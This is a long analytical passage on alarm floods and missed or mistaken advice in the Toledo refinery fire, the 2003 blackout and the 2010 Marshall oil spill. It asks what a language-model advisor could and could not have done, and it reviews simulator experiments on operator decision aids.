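| Announce every tag only once | 203 | 27 |

Deleting the six noisiest tags would have removed nearly half the alarms, including the best clue to where the liquid was coming from. This quick fix would have made the alarm report look much better, but the operators would still have received alarms at more than five times the usual flood threshold.

CSB argues that wider use of deadbands and time delays would have made the flood "more manageable", and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The first claim is convincing, because both techniques reduce repeated alarms and most of the alarms were repeats. But even without any repeats, 27 alarms would have remained in each 10 minutes, which EEMUA's scale rates as hard to cope with. Two operators sharing these equally would have had 13 or 14 each, which still counts as a flood.

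The real result would probably have been worse. Some alarms repeat because a reading returns to normal and then goes wrong again, and the operator needs to hear the second alarm. A single tag can also have both a high and a high-high alarm, so announcing each tag only once could have silenced the drum's more urgent alarm at 6:15.

The second half of CSB's claim is much less certain. If the high-flow alarm had sounded only once, an operator might have paid more attention to it, or might have missed it as one line among 203. Getting well below 27 would have required a control system that grouped alarms by cause, and designers who expected liquid in a line built for gas.

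### How monthly averages hid the danger

The refinery tracked its alarm rates, and for most of 2022 they looked acceptable. In January the console averaged 4.85 alarms an hour and was in flood for 0.18% of 10-minute periods. Even on 19 September, the day the trouble began, it averaged 9.46 an hour and was in flood for only 0.69% of the periods. The next day it averaged 254.5 an hour and was in flood 68.75% of the time, partly because the fire set off alarms.

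A monthly average hides most of that jump. If the other 29 days of September had been like January, the month would have averaged about 13 alarms an hour and spent about 2.5% of its time in flood. That much flood time misses ISA-18.2's target of 1%, but July, when units went through an ordinary start-up after maintenance, was far worse, with 31 alarms an hour and 13% of its time in flood.

A monthly target also comes too late for the people on shift. The console used up its monthly allowance of 7.2 hours soon after 2 p.m. on the 20th, before the managers met and more than four hours before the fire, but the target did not require anyone to act at that point.

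ISA-18.2 already calls for plants to count their alarm floods and record each flood's length, number of alarms and peak rate. CSB asked ISA to add targets for all four measures, and in May 2025 CSB classed the request as open, with an acceptable response.

Targets for individual alarm floods might have drawn attention to the crude tower earlier. In August 2022, a week or two after start-up, a furnace tripped and the tower lost all three of its pumparounds, the loops that cool it by taking out hot liquid and returning it cooler. It lost all three again on the evening of the fire. A review of each flood could have led somebody to ask what operators should do when all three are lost, although they could not have worked out the answer from the alarm counts alone.

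The refinery, which now belongs to Ohio Refining Company, has moved faster than ISA. According to CSB, its alarm philosophy now includes EEMUA's guidance on alarm rates after an upset, and it analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly. When a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes, the event goes onto a list, and the process control team has to review it and find a remedy. A rationalisation has also "significantly improved" the alarms on the crude unit's console. *Board Action Report* (Lyon, 2024) records that all three board members voted to close the recommendation in December 2024. The published summary gives no new alarm rates, so it is impossible to say how many alarms the same upset would produce today.

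### Testing an advisor against the record

A capable advisor with access to live readings, alarms, procedures and old incident reports would have had several chances to help the night shift, provided it could post messages without being asked.

The first was the handover. The managers' meeting had produced at least one useful instruction, to lower the temperature of the oil leaving the furnace and so reduce the pressure in the crude tower. The night shift instead took over with instructions to restore the pumparounds. An advisor could have passed on the meeting's advice if it had the notes, but the summary was in an unsent email, and few companies would let control room software read a manager's drafts. CSB also lists the board operator's shift log for that day as missing. An advisor might have pointed out the gap and prompted someone to fill it, though a checklist at shift change could do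 the same.

The full notes might even have done some harm. Two operators, one of them new to the job, would have read that senior staff had considered a shutdown and decided against it. This could have made the operators less willing to order one themselves.

At 5:41, an advisor that finds documents could have been very useful. According to a citation from the US workplace safety regulator, which CSB reproduces, the refinery's existing procedure for bypassing the coker gas plant required the naphtha valve to stay closed. The right message would have been short: "Keep this valve closed. The tower can overflow into the fuel gas drum." But the operators had less than two minutes as the overhead drum filled, and they would not have stopped to type a question. The advisor would have had to recognise what they were about to do and interrupt them.

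The advisor would also have needed to suggest another way to handle the naphtha. The line to storage was already at its limit, and the CSB did not consider using the manual bypass valve realistic in the time available. The safest advice may have been to let the compressor trip and lose another unit. Losing a unit is expensive, and operators would have found it hard to accept that advice from software within two minutes, particularly if the software had been wrong before.

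An advisor could at least have checked the operators' plan with arithmetic. They meant to use the hydrotreater's feed drum, which sits beyond the absorber tower. The drum holds roughly 15,000 gallons and was about 36% full, leaving room for about 9,600 gallons. At 18,700 barrels a day, or 545 gallons a minute, the drum would have filled in about 18 minutes even with the tower's outlet open. The true flow was higher, but the meter could not read above 18,700. The plan therefore offered a short delay at best, which the operators could have used to cut the crude feed or shut down.

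### Tracing the liquid

An advisor could have helped most between 5:53, when the absorber tower's alarms sounded, and 6:09, when naphtha began to overflow. For those 16 minutes, the readings showed naphtha pouring into a tower whose level kept rising. An advisor could have reported this and recommended closing the valve. An operator could have checked the report within seconds by looking at the valve position and the tower level.

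The advisor would have had to explain what a full tower meant for the furnaces, though, because the operators apparently had not made that connection. They were storing naphtha in the tower on purpose, so a message that its level was high would have added nothing. One of them shelved the two alarms at 6:06, probably because the alarms seemed to report something already known.

An advisor could have missed this connection too. The refinery described the coker gas plant as "in bypass", which sounds as if it was isolated. A language model that relied on the log could easily have concluded that nothing could leave the tower through the gas lines. It would have needed an accurate drawing of the pipes and the current position of each valve. If it worked from the list of active alarms, the tower's alarms would have disappeared from its input at 6:06, three minutes before the overflow. An advisor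 should read the measurements directly and treat a shelved alarm as still active.

The flow meters were also misleading. The meter on the line to storage could not read above 10,000 barrels a day, so the screen showed a steady 10,000 when the real flow was higher. During the afternoon, this had hidden how close the overhead drum was to being out of control. To avoid miscalculating where the naphtha was going, an advisor would have had to detect that the reading was stuck at the top of the meter's range and report that the true flow was unknown.

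The CSB suggests a much simpler aid, a screen that compares the flow into each unit with the flow out. The agency had already recommended such a display to BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, where a tower also overfilled and 15 workers died. The same bad meters would have affected the display, but it would have been on screen all the time, and operators could have practised with it.

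### The 2019 incident and the two level gauges

Once the drum alarms sounded at 6:10, an advisor could have searched for earlier cases and found a very close match. In November 2019 the refinery lost its steam supply, the same overhead drum filled up, and an operator opened the same valve to the coker gas plant. Naphtha ran through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum, but the operators closed the valve before any of it reached the furnaces. The CSB says the company never communicated the incident effectively to its board operators.

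A current model could have found the 2019 report fairly easily, even though staff had a different name for the drum. Using the report well would have been harder, because the useful information was in the description of the incident and the official lesson was a distraction. The investigators had blamed a plugged pipe elsewhere in the coker gas plant, and all their recommendations were about stopping that pipe from getting too cold. An advisor that summarised the report faithfully might have sent the operators to check for ice-like deposits.

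The description also included a way to identify the liquid. Two gauges measured the bottom six feet of the fuel gas drum. One used radar, which works with any liquid. The other measured the pressure from the weight of the liquid, and the refinery had calibrated it for amine and water. Naphtha weighs only about 67% as much. When naphtha filled the six feet, the radar gauge read 100% and the pressure gauge stopped at about 67%:

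Reading = density of naphtha ÷ density used for calibration = 0.67 ÷ 0.998 = 67%

In 2019 the two readings were 100% and about 65%. In 2022, an advisor with both readings could have warned from about 6:16 p.m. that the drum was full of something much lighter than amine, probably naphtha. This warning may be the most valuable message in the test. The brothers opened the first valve to the ground about 16 minutes later, and a radio call telling them that the liquid was flammable might have stopped them.

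The same advisor could have given the opposite advice if it had been connected to the wrong data. Since August 2021, the radar reading had reached the control room screens but not the process historian, the database that stores a plant's readings. An advisor that read only the historian would have had only the pressure gauge, which showed the drum two-thirds full. At 6:32 the brothers opened a valve at that gauge, and its reading fell to zero although the drum was still full. At 6:35 a board operator radioed that the level "might have broke", meaning that it seemed to be dropping. An advisor relying on the gauge would probably have given the same assessment. A minute later an outside operator looked at the glass on the side of the drum and reported that the level was still high.

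An advisor would have had one more chance to warn people at 6:30, when a gas detector near the drum passed its alarm point of 10% of the concentration at which the vapour could burn. A horn sounded outdoors, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room, where the reading appeared only as a number. The reading reached 100% of the burnable concentration at 6:39 and again at 6:43. Software monitoring it could have warned everyone to move away from the drum up to 16 minutes before the fire, but a properly configured alarm would have done this just as well.

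All of these messages would have had to compete with the alarm flood for the operators' attention. At the average rate that evening, about five more alarms would have arrived in the half minute it takes to read a hundred-word paragraph. The high-flow alarm had already indicated the right route, apparently without effect. An advisor could have improved on it with one sentence that named the valve to close and gave the two readings that showed why. If it had commented on every problem in the refinery, the important message would probably have had no effect either.

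### A written limit or an automatic valve

Better information does not always change a decision. In the morning, experienced people standing next to the shaking pipe gave clear warnings but still waited seven minutes for permission to bypass it. By 3 p.m. the crude tower had exceeded its pressure limit eight times, but the people in the meeting still decided to keep running. An advisor that recommended a shutdown would have had to persuade the same people.

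A written limit removes much of the need for persuasion. After the fire, the refinery adopted a procedure that specifies when loss of the pumparounds or prolonged high pressure requires operators to shut the crude tower down or put the unit into circulation. CSB concludes that the procedure would have required one of these before noon on the day of the fire, nearly seven hours before the vapour ignited. An advisor would have had 16 minutes to trace the liquid before the overflow. With the procedure, the night shift would have taken over a unit already in a safe state.

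Written limits may not help much. The refinery wrote this one after the accident, when everyone knew which readings mattered, and the next upset may involve different ones. Operators may also break the rules, as they did when they opened the naphtha valve that the existing procedure required to stay closed. Some procedures already gave qualified operators full authority to shut a unit down, but one board operator saw the evening's events as a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this". A shutdown also means the plant has to start up again, which brings many alarms, as July's figures show.

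Even so, a numerical limit with a required action would very probably have done more than an advisor. It would have applied in daylight, with managers and engineers on site, and an operator could have checked it against a single pressure reading. An advisor could support such a limit by displaying the rule and counting the times the pressure went too high, but the count only needs to reach two, and the ordinary control system can do that.

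The CSB recommended that the refinery provide guidance on when an abnormal situation is becoming too hard to manage and what to do then. The Board closed this recommendation in May 2025 after accepting an alternative to what it had asked for (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report*). On the same day, it closed its recommendation on employees' authority to stop unsafe work (Messer, 2025, a second *Board Action Report*).

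An automatic valve would have depended even less on the operators. In September 2016, two years before the coker gas plant started up, design reviewers decided to delete a safeguard that would have closed the naphtha valve when the level in the absorber tower was too high. If the safeguard had been set to act at the same level as the alarms, it would have closed the valve at 5:53, 16 minutes before the overflow. But the overhead drum would then have started to fill again, and the operators might have lost the compressor they were trying to protect.

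The refinery has since limited how far the naphtha valve can open, which cuts the maximum flow from about 30,000 barrels a day to 10,000. It has also installed automatic draining on the fuel gas drum and an alarm that sounds when the drum's two gauges differ by more than 10%. This alarm gives the naphtha warning described above by subtracting one gauge reading from the other. CSB also recommended automatic overflow protection throughout the refinery. It kept that recommendation open in *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 19* (2024) because the company still had to address the remaining vessels.

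A language model might have been most useful long before the fire. In February 2020 a team reviewed the hazards of the coker gas plant, including its past incidents. They left out the overflow from three months earlier because the fuel gas drum belonged to a different unit's review. A model that searched all the refinery's records could have shown the 2019 overflow alongside the safeguard deleted in 2016. The 2019 investigators had much of this information and still missed its importance, so the search would have been useless unless an engineer followed it up. That engineer could have checked the connection by reading two documents at any time in the 31 months before the fire.

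## Missing and mistaken advice in the 2003 blackout and the 2010 Marshall oil spill

The operators at Toledo had far more alarms than they could read, whereas operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped receiving them on 14 August 2003. Their alarm software had failed without warning, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. Less than two hours later, a blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, where about 50 million people lived. In July 2010, the controllers of an oil pipeline received correct leak alarms within minutes of a rupture, but a specialist wrongly attributed them to a harmless cause, and the controllers restarted the broken line twice. A language model advisor could also fail to report a problem or wrongly explain a real alarm as harmless.

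### How FirstEnergy's alarms stopped

Grid operators rely on alarms to learn that a line has switched off (tripped) or that a voltage has crossed a limit. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its memory. The company had no alarm to warn of this failure.

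Most of the control system kept working. It still collected correct readings and sent them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found a tripped line by opening the right screen, but they had many screens and no reason to search them.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. A backup automatically took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. The start-up checks showed every process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still stalled. The staff had not told the control room about the failures and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

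The operators had other clues that something was wrong. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that any operator noticed. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms beside the time 14:14, but the operator may have written this later. For 88 minutes, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that conditions were normal. The first firm evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the trouble comes from 15:42, when an operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

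During that time three of the main lines supplying the Cleveland area failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying less than its emergency limit. Each failure shifted more power onto the remaining lines.

### What the callers told FirstEnergy

People outside the control room kept phoning with better information than the operators had.

| Time | Caller | Report | Response at FirstEnergy |
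|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company | A line the companies shared had tripped at 14:27 and come back | The operators had seen nothing at their end |
| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirmed the trip | No alarm had come in, so the operator saw no problem |
| 15:35 | A power plant and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders | The operators began to suspect trouble, probably on "somebody else's" system |
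| 15:42 | Perry nuclear plant | Continuing voltage swings, which the plant might not survive | By about 15:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system |
| 15:45 | AEP | The shared line was now out, and others were overloaded | The operators accepted that the line was out |
| 15:56 | PJM, the coordinator for a neighbouring region | Another main line was dangerously overloaded | The operators could not confirm it and thought AEP "must have lost some major stuff" |

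FirstEnergy's operators made an omission error when they missed the line failures, and the lack of alarms also led them to reject true reports. At 15:19 AEP had a confirmed record from equipment on the line, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted the absence of an alarm instead. A minute later AEP, whose instruments were working, was misled by FirstEnergy's false picture and decided to treat its own record as a "fluke".

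At 15:19, the useful check was a test of the alarm system, which an operator could have requested from the computer staff. The alarms had been silent for 65 minutes on the company's busiest day of the year, and a caller had just described an event that should have set them off. Staff later told investigators that the alarms had failed before, so another failure should have seemed plausible. Looking up the shared line on a screen would not have settled the question, because the line was back in service and would have looked normal.

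The operators had 24 minutes between the call to the computer staff and the main line failure at 16:05 that set off the wider collapse. Working alarms would have given them an hour, starting from the first main line failure. It is less clear what they would have done with the hour. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05, more than a fifth of the area's demand, could have prevented the blackout. The operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and they did not cut anyone off even after they understood that they were in trouble.

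### The regional coordinator's tools

The Midwest ISO (MISO), the regional grid reliability coordinator, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture. A second program used that picture to calculate what would overload if any one line or generator failed.

At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements, because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results from both programs by 13:07. During the repair the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

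Staff noticed at about 14:40 and turned the timer on, but the estimator failed again because another line had tripped at 14:02. At 15:09 an operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and the engineer spent about 20 more minutes trying to reconcile the numbers. Both programs were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the wider collapse began.

For the first part of the afternoon, one of MISO's tools had stopped working and nobody knew. After 14:40 the staff knew, but this helped them very little because they had no other way to make the same calculations. A third tool, which monitored selected lines, kept producing results. After 15:05 it still counted the first failed line as available, so it did not predict that losing the next one would cause an overload. This is probably a worse failure than a blank screen, because an out-of-date result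 looks the same as a correct one.

### A leak alarm with a harmless explanation

Enbridge controlled Line 6B, a 30-inch oil pipeline across Michigan, from Edmonton in Canada. The pipe burst near the town of Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Three alarms from the Marshall pumping station appeared almost together, two of them about pressure. By 6:03 the leak-detection software had given its most serious warning.

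That software calculates the expected flow and pressure in each section of the pipe and compares them with the meter readings. If too much oil seems to be missing, it raises an alarm labelled 5-minute, 20-minute or 2-hour. A shorter time means a larger suspected leak, and this was a 5-minute alarm. Enbridge relied on a specialist analyst to interpret such alarms, and at 6:05 the analyst told the operator that the cause was column separation.

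Column separation happens when the pressure in part of a pipeline falls so low that some of the liquid turns to vapour, leaving a gap in the column of oil. Oil pumped in at one end then fills the gap before any comes out at the other, so the meters at the two ends give different readings even though nothing has escaped. Column separation is common during shutdowns and start-ups, and Enbridge's instructions described the leak software as unreliable when it is present.

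A burst pipe also leaves a gap as the oil runs out, so the software can show column separation because of a rupture. The analyst used column separation to explain the alarm. The analyst may have been right that the column had separated but missed the reason.

The alarm cleared a few minutes later, and the operators stopped worrying. It had cleared only because the oil had stopped flowing, as happens after any shutdown. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero throughout the planned ten-hour shutdown.

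### The two restarts

A new shift started the line at 4:04 a.m. Within eight minutes the 5-minute alarm returned, and a second analyst also blamed column separation. This analyst then found that the software had the wrong settings for a pumping station closed for an inspection, which gave the staff another reason to distrust the alarm.

Enbridge's rules required the line to shut down if the operator could not restore the column within ten minutes. The company adopted this limit after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, when the same control centre attributed a rupture to column separation and faulty instruments and pumped for more than an hour. But in 2010 a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill a known gap, and estimated that 20 minutes would be enough. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, also recorded that Enbridge did not follow approved procedures.

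After almost an hour, the pressure leaving Marshall had not risen above 3 pounds per square inch. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." The shift lead ordered a shutdown at about 5 a.m.

At 6:35 the shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor and brought in the analyst. The supervisor said they could treat the alarms as a sign of a leak, or as column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarm "false", and the supervisor told them to try again. The second run lasted from 7:20 to 7:52, with the same alarms and almost no pressure, and at the end the operator said, "Something about this feels wrong."

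By 10:16 a third shift had asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager did not think they should, partly because "we haven't had any phone calls", and approved a third start. At 11:17 a worker from another utility called to report oil in a creek. Enbridge closed the valves around the break a minute later.

The spill had gone unrecognised for more than 17 hours. An estimated 843,444 gallons of oil escaped, and Enbridge had pumped 81% of that (683,436 gallons) during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

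### Evidence against column separation

The restarts were commission errors. The leak detection software had worked correctly, but the analysts gave the wrong advice. The NTSB describes the second-shift analyst as the "de facto team leader", and the operator, shift lead and supervisor all accepted this analyst's explanation.

The amount of missing oil did not by itself prove a leak. If the pumps had run at 396,000 gallons an hour throughout the first start, roughly 300,000 gallons would have been missing, enough to fill about 1.6 miles of empty pipe in the 293-mile Line 6B. Even so, Enbridge's procedures called for operators to treat a difference above 10% as a confirmed leak.

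Pressure was better evidence, because it should recover once enough oil has filled a gap. The shift lead had predicted that this would take 20 minutes, but the pressure had not recovered after an hour. This should have counted heavily against column separation. The staff instead concluded that the separation was severe and needed more pumping, a line of reasoning that no pressure reading could have disproved.

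They also had the wrong base rate in mind. An analyst told investigators that about three in five calls during a typical shift came from column separation, but that figure covered the whole network. Records for Line 6B showed only three column separation alarms since July 2009 and none near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat and column separation is less likely.

All these checks required only records Enbridge already had. An operator on the third shift looked back at the pressure data that morning and found the large drop from the previous evening. Anyone could have done the same before the first restart. A call to the county's emergency dispatchers might also have helped, because a resident had reported a smell of "natural gas or maybe crude oil" at 9:25 p.m., more than six hours before the pumps started. But the firefighters who responded had found nothing, so the dispatchers might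 have been reassuring too.

### What a language model advisor would need

If an advisor posts messages only when it finds a problem, a lack of messages could mean either that the plant is running normally or that the advisor has stopped. The console therefore needs an indicator that always shows whether the advisor is working. A separate program has to control the indicator, since a frozen advisor can't report that it is frozen.

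FirstEnergy's restart shows that checking that a process is running is not enough. The separate program could feed in a harmless test fault every minute and check that the right message comes out. An ordinary alarm would sound if none appeared within two minutes. If FirstEnergy had tested its alarm software this way, its operators would have known about the failure by about 14:17, 48 minutes before the first main line went out of service. They would also have needed instructions for working without alarms, such as which screens to scan and whom to phone.

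The advisor should also show the age of the oldest reading behind each piece of advice. Ordinary software should supply that age, because a language model can write "based on current data" even when the data is old. Fresh readings can still go into a wrong model of the plant, as they did at MISO, so the advice should name the assumptions it depends on, such as that a certain line is in service. A person may then catch a mistake, although MISO's operator was asked about the right line and gave the wrong answer.

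An advisor also needs a way to answer "cannot tell", and control room staff need to know what to do with that answer. Enbridge's instructions to its analysts were fairly sensible. If the software showed vapour in the pipe, the analyst was to say that the software was unreliable and that the operator had to decide whether to start. But control room staff expected to hear "valid" or "false". A valid alarm required a senior person's approval before a restart, and a false one did not. "The software can't judge this" therefore became "false", which made it easier to restart the line.

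When an advisor answers "cannot tell", the control room should respond as it would to a valid alarm until somebody finds better evidence. Engineers would need to test how often the model gives this answer when it should. The option is useless if the model almost never uses it, and the advisor helps the operator very little if it gives this answer for every second alarm.

The last requirement is that an explanation alone never cancels an alarm. To cancel one, the advisor or the operator should have to name and check a reading that would look different if the explanation were wrong. The explanation should also have a time limit. At Marshall, the explanation "column separation, pressure should recover within 20 minutes" would have expired by about 4:45 a.m., and the staff would have had to treat the event as a leak from then on.

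Even that would have been too generous, because pumping oil into the pipe to test for a hole would spill more oil if there was one. The rule should require checks that do no damage if the worst explanation is true. The staff could have kept the pumps off while they looked at the pressure history and the elevation of the land, and sent someone to Marshall.

This rule would have caused frequent shutdowns. Enbridge's analysts received on average between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift in 2010. If three in five came from column separation, keeping a line shut for each of those would have meant roughly two to five stoppages a day across the network. Managers would not have tolerated that for long, and staff already habitually exceeded the ten-minute limit. Checking the records first would clear some of these alarms quickly, so only the unresolved ones would need a shutdown.

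In a refinery, the same rule could make overload worse, because no operator could check an explanation for every alarm during an alarm flood like the one at Toledo. An advisor should still be allowed to group alarms and move the less urgent ones down the list. The strict rule makes sense for the few alarms that warn of a large release or another disaster. Those alarms should stay visible however convincing the explanation is.

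### How far the comparison goes

The adviser at Marshall was a person, and some of the failures were social. The supervisor deferred to a colleague with 20 years' experience as an operator. An operator at the terminal where the oil was due to arrive said he or she suspected a leak, but the analyst dismissed the concern and the terminal operator had other problems to handle. NTSB recommended training control room staff as teams, as airlines do with their crews. This could help people challenge one another, but it would not improve a language model's judgement. The accident also does not show whether the staff would have trusted software as much as they trusted the analyst, though they might have, given automation bias.

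The lack of a second opinion would also be a problem with language model advisors. Several people agreed to the second restart, but all relied on one person's reading of one program. Two analysts on different shifts also gave the same explanation, although one had no background in running pipelines and the other had decades of it. They used the same software and instructions. Two copies of the same language model would have even more in common, so asking the advisor again, or asking another copy, would be a weak check. Checking a pressure gauge or asking a person beside the pipe would be much better.

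A good model might have done better than the analysts. It could have compared the pressure history, the elevations and the old alarm records in seconds, and the operator on duty suspected a leak with less information. But the same model might have found Enbridge's instructions and its many past cases of column separation, and repeated the usual explanation in a well-written paragraph. Nobody can tell from the accident which would have happened.

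FirstEnergy's software is a weaker comparison in one respect, because it only passed on alarms and produced nothing when it failed. A language model advisor that loses its live data may keep answering questions. If an operator had asked one at 15:19 whether the shared line had tripped, it could have searched the frozen alarm log and replied that there was no record of a trip. The missing alarm would then have led to wrong written advice that conflicted with AEP's report.

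FirstEnergy's operators also had no other alarms to fall back on, whereas most plants would add an advisor to an alarm system that still works. If the advisor then stopped, the operators would lose some help but would still hear the alarms. The alarms would protect them less if they got used to reading the advisor's summary and stopped looking at the alarm list. A plant could measure this reliance by switching the advisor off without warning in a training simulator and timing how long the operators take to notice.

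## Simulator experiments with operators, alarms and decision aids

In a simulator, researchers can give many people the same fault and vary the help they get, such as a clearer alarm list or good advice. Accident records can't show how the same crew would have acted with different help. In the most relevant experiments, on a simulated formaldehyde plant, a software aid made people much faster at handling two fairly simple faults but gave no clear benefit during an alarm flood.

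That aid was not a language model. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which board operators used a language model advisor at a plant console. The evidence comes from experiments with older kinds of aid, mostly with students as participants.

### The formaldehyde experiments

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 volunteers for the study reported in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol vapour with air, and has six sections, 80 alarms and a console with three screens. Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, and the rest included PhD candidates and some professors. Each watched a five-minute video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes, far less than the years a board operator may spend on one plant.

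The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more tool than the group before it.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | Software aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The coloured list showed low, medium and high priority in yellow, orange and red. The researchers call the list "alarm rationalization", but it covers only a small part of the review a real plant would carry out.

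The software aid combined a probabilistic model, which engineers had built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, with a program that had learned by trial and error which control settings worked. When the aid detected a fault, it displayed the likely consequences and a shortened procedure with specific values to set. Participants could follow this advice, use the ordinary procedures or combine the two. Like an advisor, the aid diagnosed faults and recommended actions, but only for the part of the plant that its designers had modelled.

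Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order, easiest first:

- **Pressure control:** The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. The participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand before the pressure drops too far.
- **Nitrogen supply:** The main nitrogen source fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and regulate the pump in the meantime.
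- **Reactor cooling:** A cooling fault lets the reactor heat up and sets off an alarm flood. Nobody can repair this fault from the console, so the participant has to keep the temperature under control for 18 minutes, by which time an outside operator should have fixed it.

### Results for the two simple faults

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the simulator logs of 87 participants. Comparing groups 3 and 4 tests the aid best, because both had the same alarm list and procedures. In this table, "no clear difference" means that chance alone could produce a gap that large more than 5% of the time.

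| Group 4 compared with group 3 | Pressure control | Nitrogen supply | Reactor cooling (alarm flood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Faster | Faster | No clear difference |
| Recovery | Faster | Faster | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Accuracy of the setting | No clear difference | Better | No clear difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No clear difference | Better | No clear difference |
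| Error rate | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Alarms acknowledged | Fewer | No clear difference | More |

For the first two faults, the aid probably reduced the number of alarms by helping participants fix the problem before it spread. This is the best way to relieve operators, because no alarms have to be hidden from them. Participants with the aid also opened fewer procedures during the pressure fault, presumably because the short version was enough.

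The aid mainly made people faster but did not clearly reduce errors. Nearly everyone managed the pressure fault without it, so there was little room for improvement. For the nitrogen fault, the estimated chance of success in one of the paper's statistical models was 86% without the aid and 91% with it.

### Results in the alarm flood

The only clear effect of the aid during the alarm flood was that people acknowledged more alarms. They may have kept up with the list better, or they may have spent their time clicking. Amazu and colleagues treat many acknowledgements as a possible sign that someone has failed to pick out the critical alarm.

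Group 2, which had the coloured list, made fewer errors in the alarm flood than group 1 and kept the temperature under control for longer. It was less accurate, though, at setting the cooling to the value in the procedure. Moving the procedures from paper to a screen had no clear effect on errors in the flood. The coloured list was the simplest tool and gave people no advice to check, yet it may have been the most useful when alarms were most numerous.

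The researchers also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood, and the models disagree about the aid.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: white alarm list, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| 2: coloured list, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| 3: coloured list, procedures on screen | 36% | 43% |
| 4: as group 3, with the aid | 31% | 45% |

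The aid slightly lowers the chance of success in the Bayesian network, which links the variables by probabilities, but slightly raises it in the logistic regression. The logistic model has a single coefficient for the group number, so it seems to treat the groups as equal steps on a scale. Such a model will tend to make every added tool look helpful if group 4 does better than group 1 overall. The Bayesian network can estimate a higher chance of success for group 2 than for group 4, so its estimates are probably closer to what happened.

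Neither model supports a strong conclusion about the aid. Group 4 had 21 people in the analysis, so the difference between 31% and 36% is about one person.

A study with groups this small can also miss a useful effect. Suppose the true success rate in the flood was 36% without the aid. With 21 people in each group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the aid raised that rate to about 78%. It would usually miss a rise to 60%, which would still be valuable to a refinery. An 80% chance of detecting that smaller rise would require about 67 people per group.

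The paper reports nearly 100 comparisons, so about five would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if none of the tools had any effect. The aid's effect on speed in the simple faults was far too strong to be due to chance, but the coloured list's effect on errors in the alarm flood (p = 0.034) could easily be a chance result.

Besides setting off more alarms than the other faults, the flood came last, when people were tired, and involved a different part of the plant and a fault that nobody at the console could repair. Any of these other differences might explain why the aid stopped helping. Amazu and colleagues suggest that the scenario's complexity or the aid's immaturity may be responsible, and warn against relying too much on such systems. A better test would keep the fault the same and change only the number of alarms.

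The number of alarms was the best single predictor of error in the Bayesian network. Someone who handles a fault badly also sets off more alarms, so this is not direct evidence that alarms cause errors. Amazu and colleagues cite an experiment by Simonson and colleagues (2022) as one of the few to study the design of the alarm system itself.

### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. An aid could plausibly reduce workload but also weaken situation awareness, because an operator who follows a short list of steps has less reason to work out what is wrong.

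*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) looked for both effects in 47 participants, some with the aid and some without, using questionnaires, simulator logs, eye tracking and smartwatch readings. People with the aid performed better and reported a lower workload. The paper is inconsistent on situation awareness. Its abstract lists an increase among the results, while its introduction warns that the aid may reduce situation awareness and lead to over-reliance. The study used the same plant as the larger experiment and involved many of the same researchers, so it does not independently confirm that experiment's findings.

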